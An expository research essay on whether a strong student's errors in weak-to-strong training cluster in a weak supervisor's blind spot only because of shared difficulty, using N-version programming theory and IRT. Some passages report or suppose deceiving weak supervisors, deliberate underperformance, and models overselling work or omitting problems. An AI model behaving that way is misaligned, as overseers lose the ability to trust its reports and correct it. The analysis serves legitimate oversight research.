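# Whether shared example difficulty explains errors that cluster where a weak supervisor fails

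## What selective errors are and how difficulty could produce them

In weak-to-strong training, a strong AI model, the student, learns from labels provided by a less capable supervisor, which may be a model or a person. Researchers study this method because they expect people to end up in the supervisor's position, training systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. Sometimes the student makes more of its mistakes on inputs that the supervisor cannot judge. This pattern can look like a model behaving well only where someone could notice, but it can also arise because some inputs are hard for every model.

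In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI set out the standard version of the experiment. They fine-tuned a small language model, the supervisor, on correct labels. Fine-tuning means training an already general model further on one narrow task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the same original large model on correct labels. The score of this copy, called the ceiling model, shows what the large model can do when its training labels contain no mistakes.

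One of their tasks used SciQ, a collection of science questions. A model saw a question with a proposed answer and had to judge whether the answer was correct. The supervisor's labels on such tasks were probabilities, so a label of 0.95 meant near certainty that the answer was right, and a label of 0.5 meant no lean either way. Burns and colleagues summarise each experiment by the performance gap recovered:

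PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If a supervisor scores 60%, a ceiling model 80% and a student 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. This figure averages over all inputs, so two students with the same score can fail on quite different inputs.

A student can do better than the labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student, a large model, has already learned much of what the task needs during its general training, so the labels only have to draw that ability out. A forum post, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos: a reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot fit the typos into any rule, and so learns something close to the corrected text. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong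 Generalization* (2026) sorts the other explanations theorists have proposed into greater capacity in the student, heavier or different regularisation (roughly, a penalty on fitting the labels too closely), and training that stops before the student has absorbed the supervisor's errors. All of these mechanisms can fail. The forum post predicts that a strong enough student with enough data will copy the supervisor, including its errors.

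### Errors in the blind spot

The supervisor's blind spot is the set of inputs on which it is wrong or unsure, but studies define this set differently. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats an input as unknown to the supervisor when the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability below 0.75, which includes both uncertain answers and confident mistakes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) counts only inputs where the supervisor's probability is within a set distance of one half, which excludes confident mistakes. Figures from the two studies therefore describe different sets of inputs.

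For example, suppose a parent who knows arithmetic but doesn't understand physics checks a teenager's homework every evening. At the end of term, a teacher marks all of it and finds the arithmetic nearly all correct but the physics full of mistakes that the parent could not have caught.

Selective errors are student errors that are more frequent inside the supervisor's blind spot than outside it, whatever the cause. Suppose a test has 1,000 inputs and the supervisor is wrong or unsure on 140 of them. The student gets 21 of those 140 wrong (15%) and 39 of the other 860 wrong (about 4.5%), so its errors are selective. The comparison has to be between rates. The share of the student's errors that fall in the blind spot, which is the general kind of metric Osooli and colleagues use, is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test the blind spot covers. In this example the share is 35%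 (21 of 60), and the blind spot covers 14% of the test. If the blind spot covered 35% of the test, the same share would show no clustering.

### Four causes of one pattern

The teenager may get worse marks in physics because it is harder, because some questions are badly worded, or because the answer book contains misprints. The parent may have explained a law of motion wrongly, or the teenager may have rushed the physics, knowing that nobody at home would notice. The marked homework could look much the same in each case, and each explanation has a counterpart in weak-to-strong training.

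**Shared difficulty.** The difficulty of an input is the probability that a model drawn from some stated population gets it wrong. The population matters because an input that is hard for one can be easy for another. For example, Burns and colleagues note that chess puzzles rated easy based on human players' results can still be hard for models. If the same inputs are hard for both student and supervisor, their errors will overlap even if neither influences the other. The invented test above is such a case, with 800 easy inputs and 200 hard ones. The student fails on 2.5% of the easy inputs and 20% of the hard ones, and within each set it fails equally often whether or not the supervisor does.

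| Inputs | Number | In the blind spot | Student errors inside | Student errors outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 1 of 40 | 19 of 760 |
| Hard | 200 | 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 21 of 140 | 39 of 860 |

The student does worse in the blind spot because most inputs there are hard, while most of the other test inputs are easy. The supervisor's failure on an input indicates that the input is probably hard, but is otherwise unrelated to the student's failure.

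**Ambiguous inputs and wrong answer keys.** Some inputs have no single correct answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) contrasts crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the answer, with fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Much of the data in safety experiments is closer to fuzzy, since the "correct" label records which of two responses an annotator preferred. Suppose informed judges would split evenly over a pair of responses. A well-calibrated supervisor then gives a probability near one half, which puts the pair in its blind spot, and any student, however capable, will disagree with the recorded preference about half the time.

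A wrong answer key has a similar effect. If both models give the true answer, both are marked wrong, so more able models will fail together on that item more often. Faulty items are also hard to tell from difficult ones by results alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes developers checking their training tasks by having a strong model attempt them, then discarding any it failed to solve within a fixed number of tries. A filter like that will remove very hard but sound tasks as well as broken ones.

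A student can also inherit errors in the blind spot by learning from the supervisor's wrong or uncertain labels. The student never sees the supervisor's label for a test input, but it can learn a rule behind the labels in its training data and apply that rule to similar inputs. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, simply fitting the labels should lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, including its errors.

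How much of the supervisor's error a student picks up depends on the kind of error as well as the number of errors. If a supervisor mislabels all the longest inputs, the student can learn that pattern, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example with two hypothetical worlds. The supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both, but the student's expected error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the largest supervisor error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

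Osooli and colleagues contrast failures that the student inherits from weak supervision with failures that arise where the supervisor is uncertain. These categories overlap because the student also trains on the supervisor's uncertain labels. If many of those labels are probabilities near one half, the student learns to make uncertain predictions on inputs that its base model might have classified correctly. This is why it matters to compare the student with a ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes a persistent gap in the literature between weakly supervised students and models trained on correct labels, and inherited error is the obvious candidate to explain at least part of it.

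Selective errors can also arise when the student's behaviour depends on what the supervisor can check. The student could do better in the blind spot but does worse because the supervisor cannot judge the result. In the most alarming version, Yang and colleagues claim that strong students may deceive weak supervisors, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) already cites this as an existing phenomenon. But behaviour can depend on checking without any plan to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes outputs look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They expect this even from systems that are not scheming, by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

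Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports similar behaviour in daily use of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models, which oversell their work, skip steps and leave problems unmentioned, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. The essay attributes this mainly to poor incentives in training and does not interpret it as intentional sabotage. It also acknowledges that many of its examples don't fall clearly on one side of the line between alignment and capability problems. Difficult tasks are often also hard to check, so everyday use will rarely separate the effects of the two.

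This last cause has an extra requirement in plain weak-to-strong training. The supervisor supplies labels in advance and does not review the student's answers, so it has no chance to catch some errors and miss others. The student's behaviour can therefore depend on the supervisor's limits only if the training data contain information about where those limits lie. Probability labels clearly contain this information, but students may not use it.

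The shared-difficulty explanation is the hypothesis that student and supervisor err together only because the same inputs are hard or ambiguous for both. Wrong answer keys count as ambiguity here because they also lower any model's score without the supervisor passing anything to the student. The hypothesis excludes inherited errors, which the student learns from the supervisor. These can be as unintentional as errors on hard questions, but they are an effect of the supervision and would change with a different supervisor.

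### What a null hypothesis can settle

A null hypothesis is an explanation that researchers assume in order to test whether the data fit it badly. What a poor fit shows depends on which hypothesis they choose. The easiest one to test here is that the student errs equally often inside and outside the blind spot. The invented test above would count heavily against that hypothesis, even though difficulty alone causes the difference in error rates.

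Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, find a similar weakness in research on scheming by AI systems. "Perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis", they write, because quirks in the inputs and randomness in the outputs produce lapses without any ill intent. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers collected impressive strings of signs but did not ask how often an animal signing more or less at random until it got a treat would produce them. One of their modern examples is very close to the present problem. A study of chess-playing models counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, without ruling out that the model had simply played a bad move.

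Shared difficulty is a better null hypothesis because it already predicts some clustering, so only clustering beyond that amount counts against it. But a result in either direction supports only a limited conclusion.

If the data fit the null, researchers should suspend judgement, as Cousineau (2025) argues in *There are no alternative hypotheses in tests of null hypotheses*. *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure* quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher making the same point decades earlier, that experiments may disprove a null hypothesis but never establish it. A good fit does not rule out selective errors. The blind spot may contain too few inputs for a moderate excess of errors to stand out, or the student might underperform only on the hardest inputs, where the null already predicts failures. To argue that selectivity is absent, researchers would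 need what Cousineau calls a dual test. They would specify a rival hypothesis of definite size, for instance that the student errs in the blind spot ten percentage points more often than difficulty predicts, and collect enough data to reject it if it is false.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a test bears on all of its assumptions at once, so data that fit the null badly do not show which assumption failed. A test of shared difficulty relies on a measure of difficulty, and if that measure is crude, leftover differences in difficulty will look like selectivity. The test also assumes that researchers fixed the boundary of the blind spot before they looked at the student's errors. Even if all the supporting assumptions hold and the null is false, rejecting it does not show deception, because inherited error or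 training pressure of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues describe could also explain the result.

Greenland and colleagues also advise researchers to care more about the size of an effect than about whether it is statistically significant, which applies here. Researchers first need to know how much clustering shared difficulty predicts for a given student and supervisor, because without that baseline they can't tell whether the observed errors cluster more than expected. They also need to know which comparisons could rule out shared difficulty by holding an input's difficulty fixed while varying either the supervisor's ability to judge it or the supervision itself.

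## Why independent predictors fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced a version of this baseline problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority output. The case for the method assumed that the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Aircraft and railway engineers were already using pairs of separately written programs, so it mattered whether this assumption was true. The resulting mathematics applies to any two fallible predictors, including a supervisor and a student.

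### The Eckhardt and Lee model

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered all the programmers who might have taken on a given job. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of these programmers whose programs fail on input x, which is the earlier definition of difficulty with programs in place of models. They treated writing one version as drawing one program at random, so two teams working in isolation make two independent draws.

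A randomly drawn program fails on input x with probability θ(x). Its overall failure rate is therefore E[θ], the average of θ over inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.

Now draw a second program independently and run both on the same x. Once x is fixed, the failure of one program says nothing about the other. This is conditional independence, and it means that both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over inputs gives

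P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Substituting,

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two programs' average failure probabilities gives E[θ]². The probability that both fail is E[θ]² plus the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs written in perfect isolation will fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

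Eckhardt and Lee use two similar coins as a comparison. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes the 0.6 condition slightly more likely, which makes tails slightly more likely for the other coin too.

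The effect can be much larger. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A team writes one of the four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The programs with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 fail on input x3, so its difficulty, the probability that a team's program fails on it, is 0.6.

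| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty θ | Adds to single failure | Adds to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| x3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| x4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| x5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

A single program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail on the same input with probability 0.0058², or about 0.0000336. The true figure is 0.0037, which is 110 times higher. A program that fails on about one in 170 inputs overall therefore fails on 64% of the inputs where another program has failed.

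These programs are very reliable, yet their failures are strongly dependent. Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate does not indicate independence, because dependence comes from how unevenly failures are spread across inputs. Programs that had a one-half probability of failing on each input would be useless, but they would fail independently. Capable models are more like the five-input example, since they handle most inputs almost perfectly and make nearly all their mistakes on a few.

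### Programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the best-known test of independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random test cases to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

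Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of joint failures would be 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

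The rejection of independence is beyond serious doubt, but it is little evidence about the cause. Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs drawn independently from one population can fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which nobody would expect of a real task. Similarly, rejecting the hypothesis that a student errs equally often inside and outside the supervisor's blind spot leaves the cause open, because either shared difficulty or copying would produce that result.

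Other details of the experiment support the difficulty explanation. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so copying between classmates is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem are harder than others. They also proposed a different explanation, that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, which would leave a disproportionate number of shared faults in the final programs.

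Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Using 23 models and three programming languages, the agents produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance test. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two conditions that require the smallest circle enclosing three points. Many agents instead computed the circle passing through all three points, which is sometimes larger.

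The two teams explain similar faults differently. Knight and Leveson thought that none of their common faults came from the specification. One of those faults was comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases because the specification required comparisons at limited precision. Knight and Leveson attributed this fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Ron and colleagues found a closely related problem, in which agents measured an angle in a different but mathematically equivalent way and got different borderline answers, but they blamed an ambiguity in the specification. So experts can disagree about whether an input is hard or ambiguous, even when the specification is short and carefully checked.

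The circle mistake also shows that θ reflects how common an error is, regardless of its cause. If a third of a population makes a mistake, the inputs that expose it have a difficulty of one third, whether the geometry is hard or that third learned the mistake from the same bad source. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the possible confounders in their experiment. Language models that learned from much the same text may share misconceptions, and under this definition those misconceptions count as difficulty.

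### When two predictors find different things hard

A supervisor and a student usually differ in size and often in training, so it is a stretch to treat them as two draws from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, for instance in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. On a fixed input the two versions still fail independently, with joint probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

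P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. If the two difficulty functions are identical, it equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. It can also be negative, if one method tends to succeed where the other fails, which makes joint failures rarer than under independence. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and negative in data from another experiment, in which researchers planted faults in programs. They call the negative case rather contrived.

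For a supervisor and a student, the covariance translates directly into clustering. Suppose for simplicity that the blind spot contains only the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong, and that these make up a share p of the test. Then a little algebra gives

student's error rate inside − student's error rate outside = Cov(θA, θB) / (p × (1 − p))

where A is now the supervisor and B the student. The shared-difficulty explanation therefore predicts selective errors whenever the covariance is positive, and how selective they are depends on how closely the two models agree about what is hard.

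Shared difficulty can also predict a lower student error rate where the supervisor fails. Suppose half of a test is arithmetic and half is specialised facts. The supervisor errs on 10% of the arithmetic and 40% of the facts, while the student errs on 8% of the arithmetic and 2% of the facts. If their errors are independent within each half, the student errs on 3.2% of the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong and 5.6% of those it gets right. If the student's error rates on these two groups were instead equal, its errors would cluster where the supervisor fails more than difficulty predicts, but a researcher who used equal rates as the baseline would miss this.

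### How much clustering difficulty predicts

In most cases the two models will probably agree roughly on which inputs are hard. The following invented example has 10,000 inputs in three classes. Within each class every input is equally hard, and the two models err independently.

| Class | Inputs | Supervisor wrong | Student wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,000 | 300 (5%) | 60 (1%) | 3 |
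| Medium | 3,000 | 900 (30%) | 300 (10%) | 90 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) | 350 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,900 | 860 | 443 |

The student errs on 443 (23.3%) of the 1,900 inputs that the supervisor gets wrong and 417 (5.1%) of the 8,100 that the supervisor gets right. It is about 4.5 times as likely to err where the supervisor fails, and 52% of its errors fall on the 19% of inputs that the supervisor gets wrong. As in the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard inputs, the whole effect comes from differences in difficulty between the two groups. Hard inputs make up 37% of the supervisor's failures but under 4% of its successes.

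A stronger student might err on 0.1% of the easy inputs, 2% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones. It would make fewer than half as many errors as the original student, but a larger share of them (62%) would fall on inputs the supervisor gets wrong. Its error rate would be 12.0% on those inputs and 1.7% on the inputs the supervisor gets right, so the ratio of the two rates would rise from about 4.5 to about 7.

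Someone tracking these figures across increasingly large students might conclude that errors cluster more as models become more capable, even though difficulty alone produces the pattern. The gap between the two error rates, however, shrinks from 18 percentage points to 10, because the stronger student makes fewer errors of every kind. Clustering therefore appears to grow if a researcher divides one rate by the other, and to shrink if they subtract.

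The ratio and the share rise because the stronger student has eliminated nine in ten of its errors on easy inputs but only four in ten on hard ones. As a result, 82% of its remaining errors, up from 58%, are on hard inputs, where the supervisor usually fails.

A wider capability gap does not always have this effect. The table below compares the two students above with four other cases, again assuming independence within each class. The percentages in the left-hand column are error rates on easy, medium and hard inputs.

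| Case | Student's error rate inside the blind spot | Outside | Ratio | Share of errors inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student (1%, 10%, 50%) | 23.3% | 5.1% | 4.5 | 52% |
| Stronger student (0.1%, 2%, 30%) | 12.0% | 1.7% | 7.1 | 62% |
| Errors halved in every class (0.5%, 5%, 25%) | 11.7% | 2.6% | 4.5 | 52% |
| Gains mainly on hard inputs (1%, 5%, 10%) | 6.2% | 2.4% | 2.6 | 38% |
| Stronger student with random slips (1.1%, 3%, 31%) | 13.0% | 2.7% | 4.8 | 53% |
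| Original student, weaker supervisor (20%, 50%, 80%) | 16.1% | 4.6% | 3.5 | 65% |

The ratio and the share stay the same if a student improves by the same factor in every class, and both fall if it improves mostly on hard inputs. Random slips also weaken the clustering, especially for strong students, which make few other errors. In the table, one extra slip per hundred inputs cancels most of the rise in the ratio. If the supervisor failed equally often in all three classes, there would be no clustering, however strong the student.

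Weakening the supervisor also widens the gap. In the last row, the student is unchanged, but the share of its errors in the blind spot rises to 65% and the ratio falls to 3.5. The share rises mainly because the blind spot now covers 35% of the test instead of 19%. An experiment that varies both models at once will mix this effect with the others.

There is no general rule about which of these patterns to expect. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, considered the related question of how debugging changes the difficulty of inputs for a population of programs. They concluded that debugging could make difficulty more or less even across inputs, and that nobody had worked out the conditions for each. For language models, too, the baseline has to be measured on the particular models and task.

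However, the share of the student's errors that fall in the blind spot has an upper limit, because it is an average of the supervisor's error rates in the three classes, weighted by where the student's errors fall. With the original supervisor, the expected share cannot exceed 70%, even if every student error is on a hard input, and the ratio cannot exceed about 10. A much larger figure on a big test would count against this particular null hypothesis. But the limit assumes that the supervisor is equally likely to err on every input in a class. If the hard class includes some inputs that the supervisor always gets wrong, a student that errs only on those will have 100% of its errors in the blind spot.

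### Difficulty that the classes miss

In the example, all inputs in a class are equally hard, but real classes will not be so uniform. Littlewood and colleagues warn that independence within a class of inputs is usually a false assumption, since inputs of the same kind tend to cause similar trouble for both developers. The covariance then comes from differences in difficulty both between and within classes, and a baseline built on classes alone includes only the part from differences between them.

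Suppose the hard class contains two groups of equal size. The supervisor errs on 50% of one and 90% of the other, and the original student errs on 20% and 80% respectively. The class averages are still 70% and 50%, so they do not reveal the two groups. But the student now errs on 26.5% of the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong and 4.4% of those it gets right, a ratio of 6.0 instead of 4.5. Compared with the three-class baseline, this would look like an excess that difficulty cannot explain.

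### Difficulty for two particular models

Eckhardt and Lee's theorem describes the average over many random draws, but an experiment usually involves one trained supervisor and one trained student. A particular pair of programs may be far from that average. The two could fail on entirely separate inputs even if every input were equally hard for the population they were drawn from. Eckhardt and Lee compare drawing conclusions from such a pair to calling a coin biased after two heads in two tosses.

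Littlewood and colleagues consider two fixed programs whose behaviour is completely known. Each program either fails on a given input or doesn't, so there are no probabilities between 0 and 1 to represent difficulty. The rate of joint failure still equals the product of the two failure rates plus a covariance, but that covariance is only another measure of how much the failures overlap and cannot explain why they do.

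Researchers therefore have to state a population before they can define difficulty. The population might be copies of a model retrained with different random seeds, or different models of similar size. Estimating θ then takes many answers to each input. Littlewood and colleagues thought this unrealistic for new software, although van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, drew on more than 2.5 million programs submitted to an online competition.

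The choice of population also determines which errors are attributed to difficulty under the null hypothesis. Suppose researchers estimate the student's θ by retraining it many times on the same supervisor's labels. If those labels teach the student certain errors, most of the copies will make them, so the affected inputs will have a high θ and the inherited errors will look like the result of difficulty. The same would happen if every copy deliberately underperformed on the same inputs. A test of the shared-difficulty explanation should use models that never trained on the supervisor's labels, such as retrained copies of the ceiling model.

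### Labels as a shared influence

Training on a supervisor's labels also violates the model's central assumption, that each version is drawn independently of the others. In *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) call this the independent sampling assumption. They doubt that it often holds even for human teams, which may have had the same education or receive the same corrections to a specification.

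Popov and Littlewood worked out what a shared influence does in the case of debugging. Suppose two teams write programs independently and then debug them with the same set of tests. Some sets of tests will expose the faults that matter for a given input x, and others will miss them. The two programs therefore tend to improve together or stay faulty together, and even on a fixed input their failures are no longer independent:

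P(both fail on x) = (average failure rate on x)² + variance of that rate between sets of tests

This is Eckhardt and Lee's result again, with the shared tests in place of the shared input. Popov and Littlewood suggest treating wrong instructions sent to every team in much the same way, except that the instructions create failures instead of removing them. They left the details for later work. A supervisor's mistaken labels are similar to such instructions, although here the supervisor is also one of the two predictors being compared.

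For a supervisor and a student, the dependence adds a third term to Littlewood and Miller's formula:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[Cov(A fails, B fails | x)]

The new term is the covariance that remains once the input is fixed, averaged over inputs. It is zero under the shared-difficulty explanation and positive if students tend to repeat the mistakes of whichever supervisor trained them. But it does not capture all inherited error. If every supervisor in the population makes the same mistake, all of their students may learn it, and those inputs will have a high θ for both supervisors and students.

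In the three-class example, suppose the original student also repeats a tenth of the supervisor's mistakes that it would otherwise have avoided. It then errs on 31.0% of the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong and, as before, on 5.1% of the rest. The ratio of these rates is 6.0, the same as when the hard class contained two hidden groups of unequal difficulty and the student had learned nothing from the supervisor.

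## How difficulty and ambiguity are measured

If a baseline misses part of the variation in difficulty, a student and its supervisor can share more errors than the baseline predicts, even when the student does not copy the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers therefore need to estimate the difficulty of each input. The available measures often rank the same inputs differently because each describes difficulty for a different group of people or models.

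| Measure | What researchers compute | Whose difficulty it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | A school grade, an expert's rating or a count of solution steps | People, as the rater imagines them |
| Human error rates | The share of test-takers who answer wrongly | The people who took the test |
| Error rates across models | The share of a pool of models that answer wrongly | The models in the pool |
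| IRT difficulty | A position on a scale, estimated together with each test-taker's ability | The people or models in the pool |
| Ceiling model's error or confidence | The error rate of retrained copies, or the probability that one copy gives the correct answer | The student's base model after training on correct labels |
| Training signals | How late in training a model learns an example, or how much its prediction changes on the way | One model in one training run |

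The simplest form of item response theory (IRT), the Rasch model, gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, and predicts the probability of a correct answer from the difference between them. If every model answers every question, the difficulty numbers rank the questions in the same order as their error rates. The adjustment for ability matters when different models answer different questions, because a question that only weak models attempted would otherwise seem harder than it is.

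A pool of models only approximates the supervisor and student in a particular experiment. Retrained copies of the ceiling model match the student more closely. It takes less compute to train one copy and use its margin, which is the distance between its predicted probability and the point where its answer would flip. But the margin is a good guide to difficulty only if the model is less confident on examples it is more likely to get wrong.

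Difficulty can be estimated from training signals, such as the probability a model gives to each example's label as training goes on (Swayamdipta et al., 2020). In weak-to-strong experiments, these signals should come from the ceiling model's training rather than the student's, since a student might learn an easy input late only because the supervisor labelled it wrongly.

### Difficulty according to thousands of models

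Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted a Rasch model, a type of IRT model, to each of six public benchmarks of science, mathematics and reasoning. They used answers from a public leaderboard, given by between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per benchmark. They then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins by difficulty.

The resulting order is very stable. Rankings based on a random quarter of the models had a rank correlation of at least 0.998 with the full ranking, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Two newer models that were not used in the fitting also did worse in the harder bins. However, many entries on such leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, so a random quarter of the pool resembles the whole much more closely than a different population of models would.

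Human measures of difficulty, including school grades, expert ratings and the kind of reasoning a question requires, mostly had correlations below 0.3 with IRT difficulty. The number of solution steps correlated with IRT difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. Kordi and colleagues used only the hardest level of MATH, which may have removed much of the variation in difficulty that step counts could reflect. Longer answers went with harder questions in MATH (0.56) but with easier ones in the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro (−0.28).

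A postgraduate-level question about depositing thin films was among the easiest tenth for models, while a high-school statistics question about the smallest sample that would give a poll a certain margin of error was among the hardest tenth. The standard formula for the statistics question gives 1,536.6, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so many models may have rounded down.

Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time and tested each on the other nine bins. Compared with the same model without fine-tuning, scores improved most on bins of similar difficulty to the training bin. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes became losses. For example, training on the hardest questions in BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, lowered scores on the easy ones. Transfer was almost absent in ARC, a set of school science questions, and moderate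 in GSM8K for Qwen models but not for Llama models.

These results conflict with those of Hase and colleagues (2024), who found that training on easy data often prepared models for hard questions about as well as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they relied on human measures of difficulty, which classify as "hard" many questions that are easy for models.

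A weak supervisor's correct labels are mostly on inputs that it finds easy, so the student sees fewer reliable examples of hard ones. If what the student learns from easy inputs doesn't carry over to hard ones, it will do worse on them than the ceiling model, even if it copies none of the supervisor's mistakes. This shortfall would closely follow difficulty, but the supervision would cause it, so the shared-difficulty explanation wouldn't cover it.

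### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Grades and step counts only roughly track what people find hard, which might explain their weak correlation with IRT difficulty. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, avoided this problem by using exams with measured human difficulty. One was the United States Medical Licensing Examination, where over 300 medical students had answered each question. They gave the exams to 21 language models and estimated a Rasch difficulty for each question from the models' answers.

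The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for people was 0.13 for the medical exam, about 0.3 for two tests of reading and verbal skills, and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. These figures are low partly because the exams were easy for the models. About three-quarters of the medical questions were solved by at least 90% of the models, which leaves little variation to rank. Still, even among the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by nine in ten models. Questions that were easy for people but hard for models were rare. In each exam, at most 1.3% of the third that people found easiest were failed by most models.

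This asymmetry matters when the supervisor is a person. If people and models mostly disagree about which questions are hard, shared difficulty still predicts a little clustering, because models rarely fail on questions that people find easy. The rank correlation is a poor guide to how much clustering to expect, because it gives the order of questions that nearly every model passes as much weight as the order of the few that many models fail.

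Researchers without test data from people might ask a language model how hard people would find each question, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty. GPT-5's ratings correlated less closely (0.34) than those of the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). The ratings also barely predicted which questions the models themselves would get wrong.

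Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found much the same with ten models and 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high-school exam. The best correlation was 0.37, and every model rated the questions as easier than they were for students. OpenAI's o3 gave ratings about three points too low on a ten-point scale. Before correction for this bias, always guessing the average difficulty would have given a smaller typical error than any model did.

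More capable models may be even worse at judging difficulty. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to sort questions from a college-admission reading and writing test into easy, medium and hard. GPT-5.4 identified fewer than 5% of the hard questions as hard and called 57% of them easy, while the older GPT-4.1 identified 43%. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student would improve its ratings considerably, but similar instructions had mixed effects on other models. A much smaller language model trained on questions of known difficulty did slightly better than any of the large ones, so researchers with some human data should probably use it to train a dedicated predictor.

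### Whether difficulty is intrinsic

Li and colleagues call a question's IRT difficulty its "intrinsic machine difficulty". The word "intrinsic" is defensible because, as Brant and colleagues explain, an error rate depends on who takes the test, whereas IRT difficulty hardly depends on the sample if the model fits well. If a strong class and a weak class take the same exam, their error rates will differ, but IRT can attribute the difference to ability and give each question the same difficulty for both classes.

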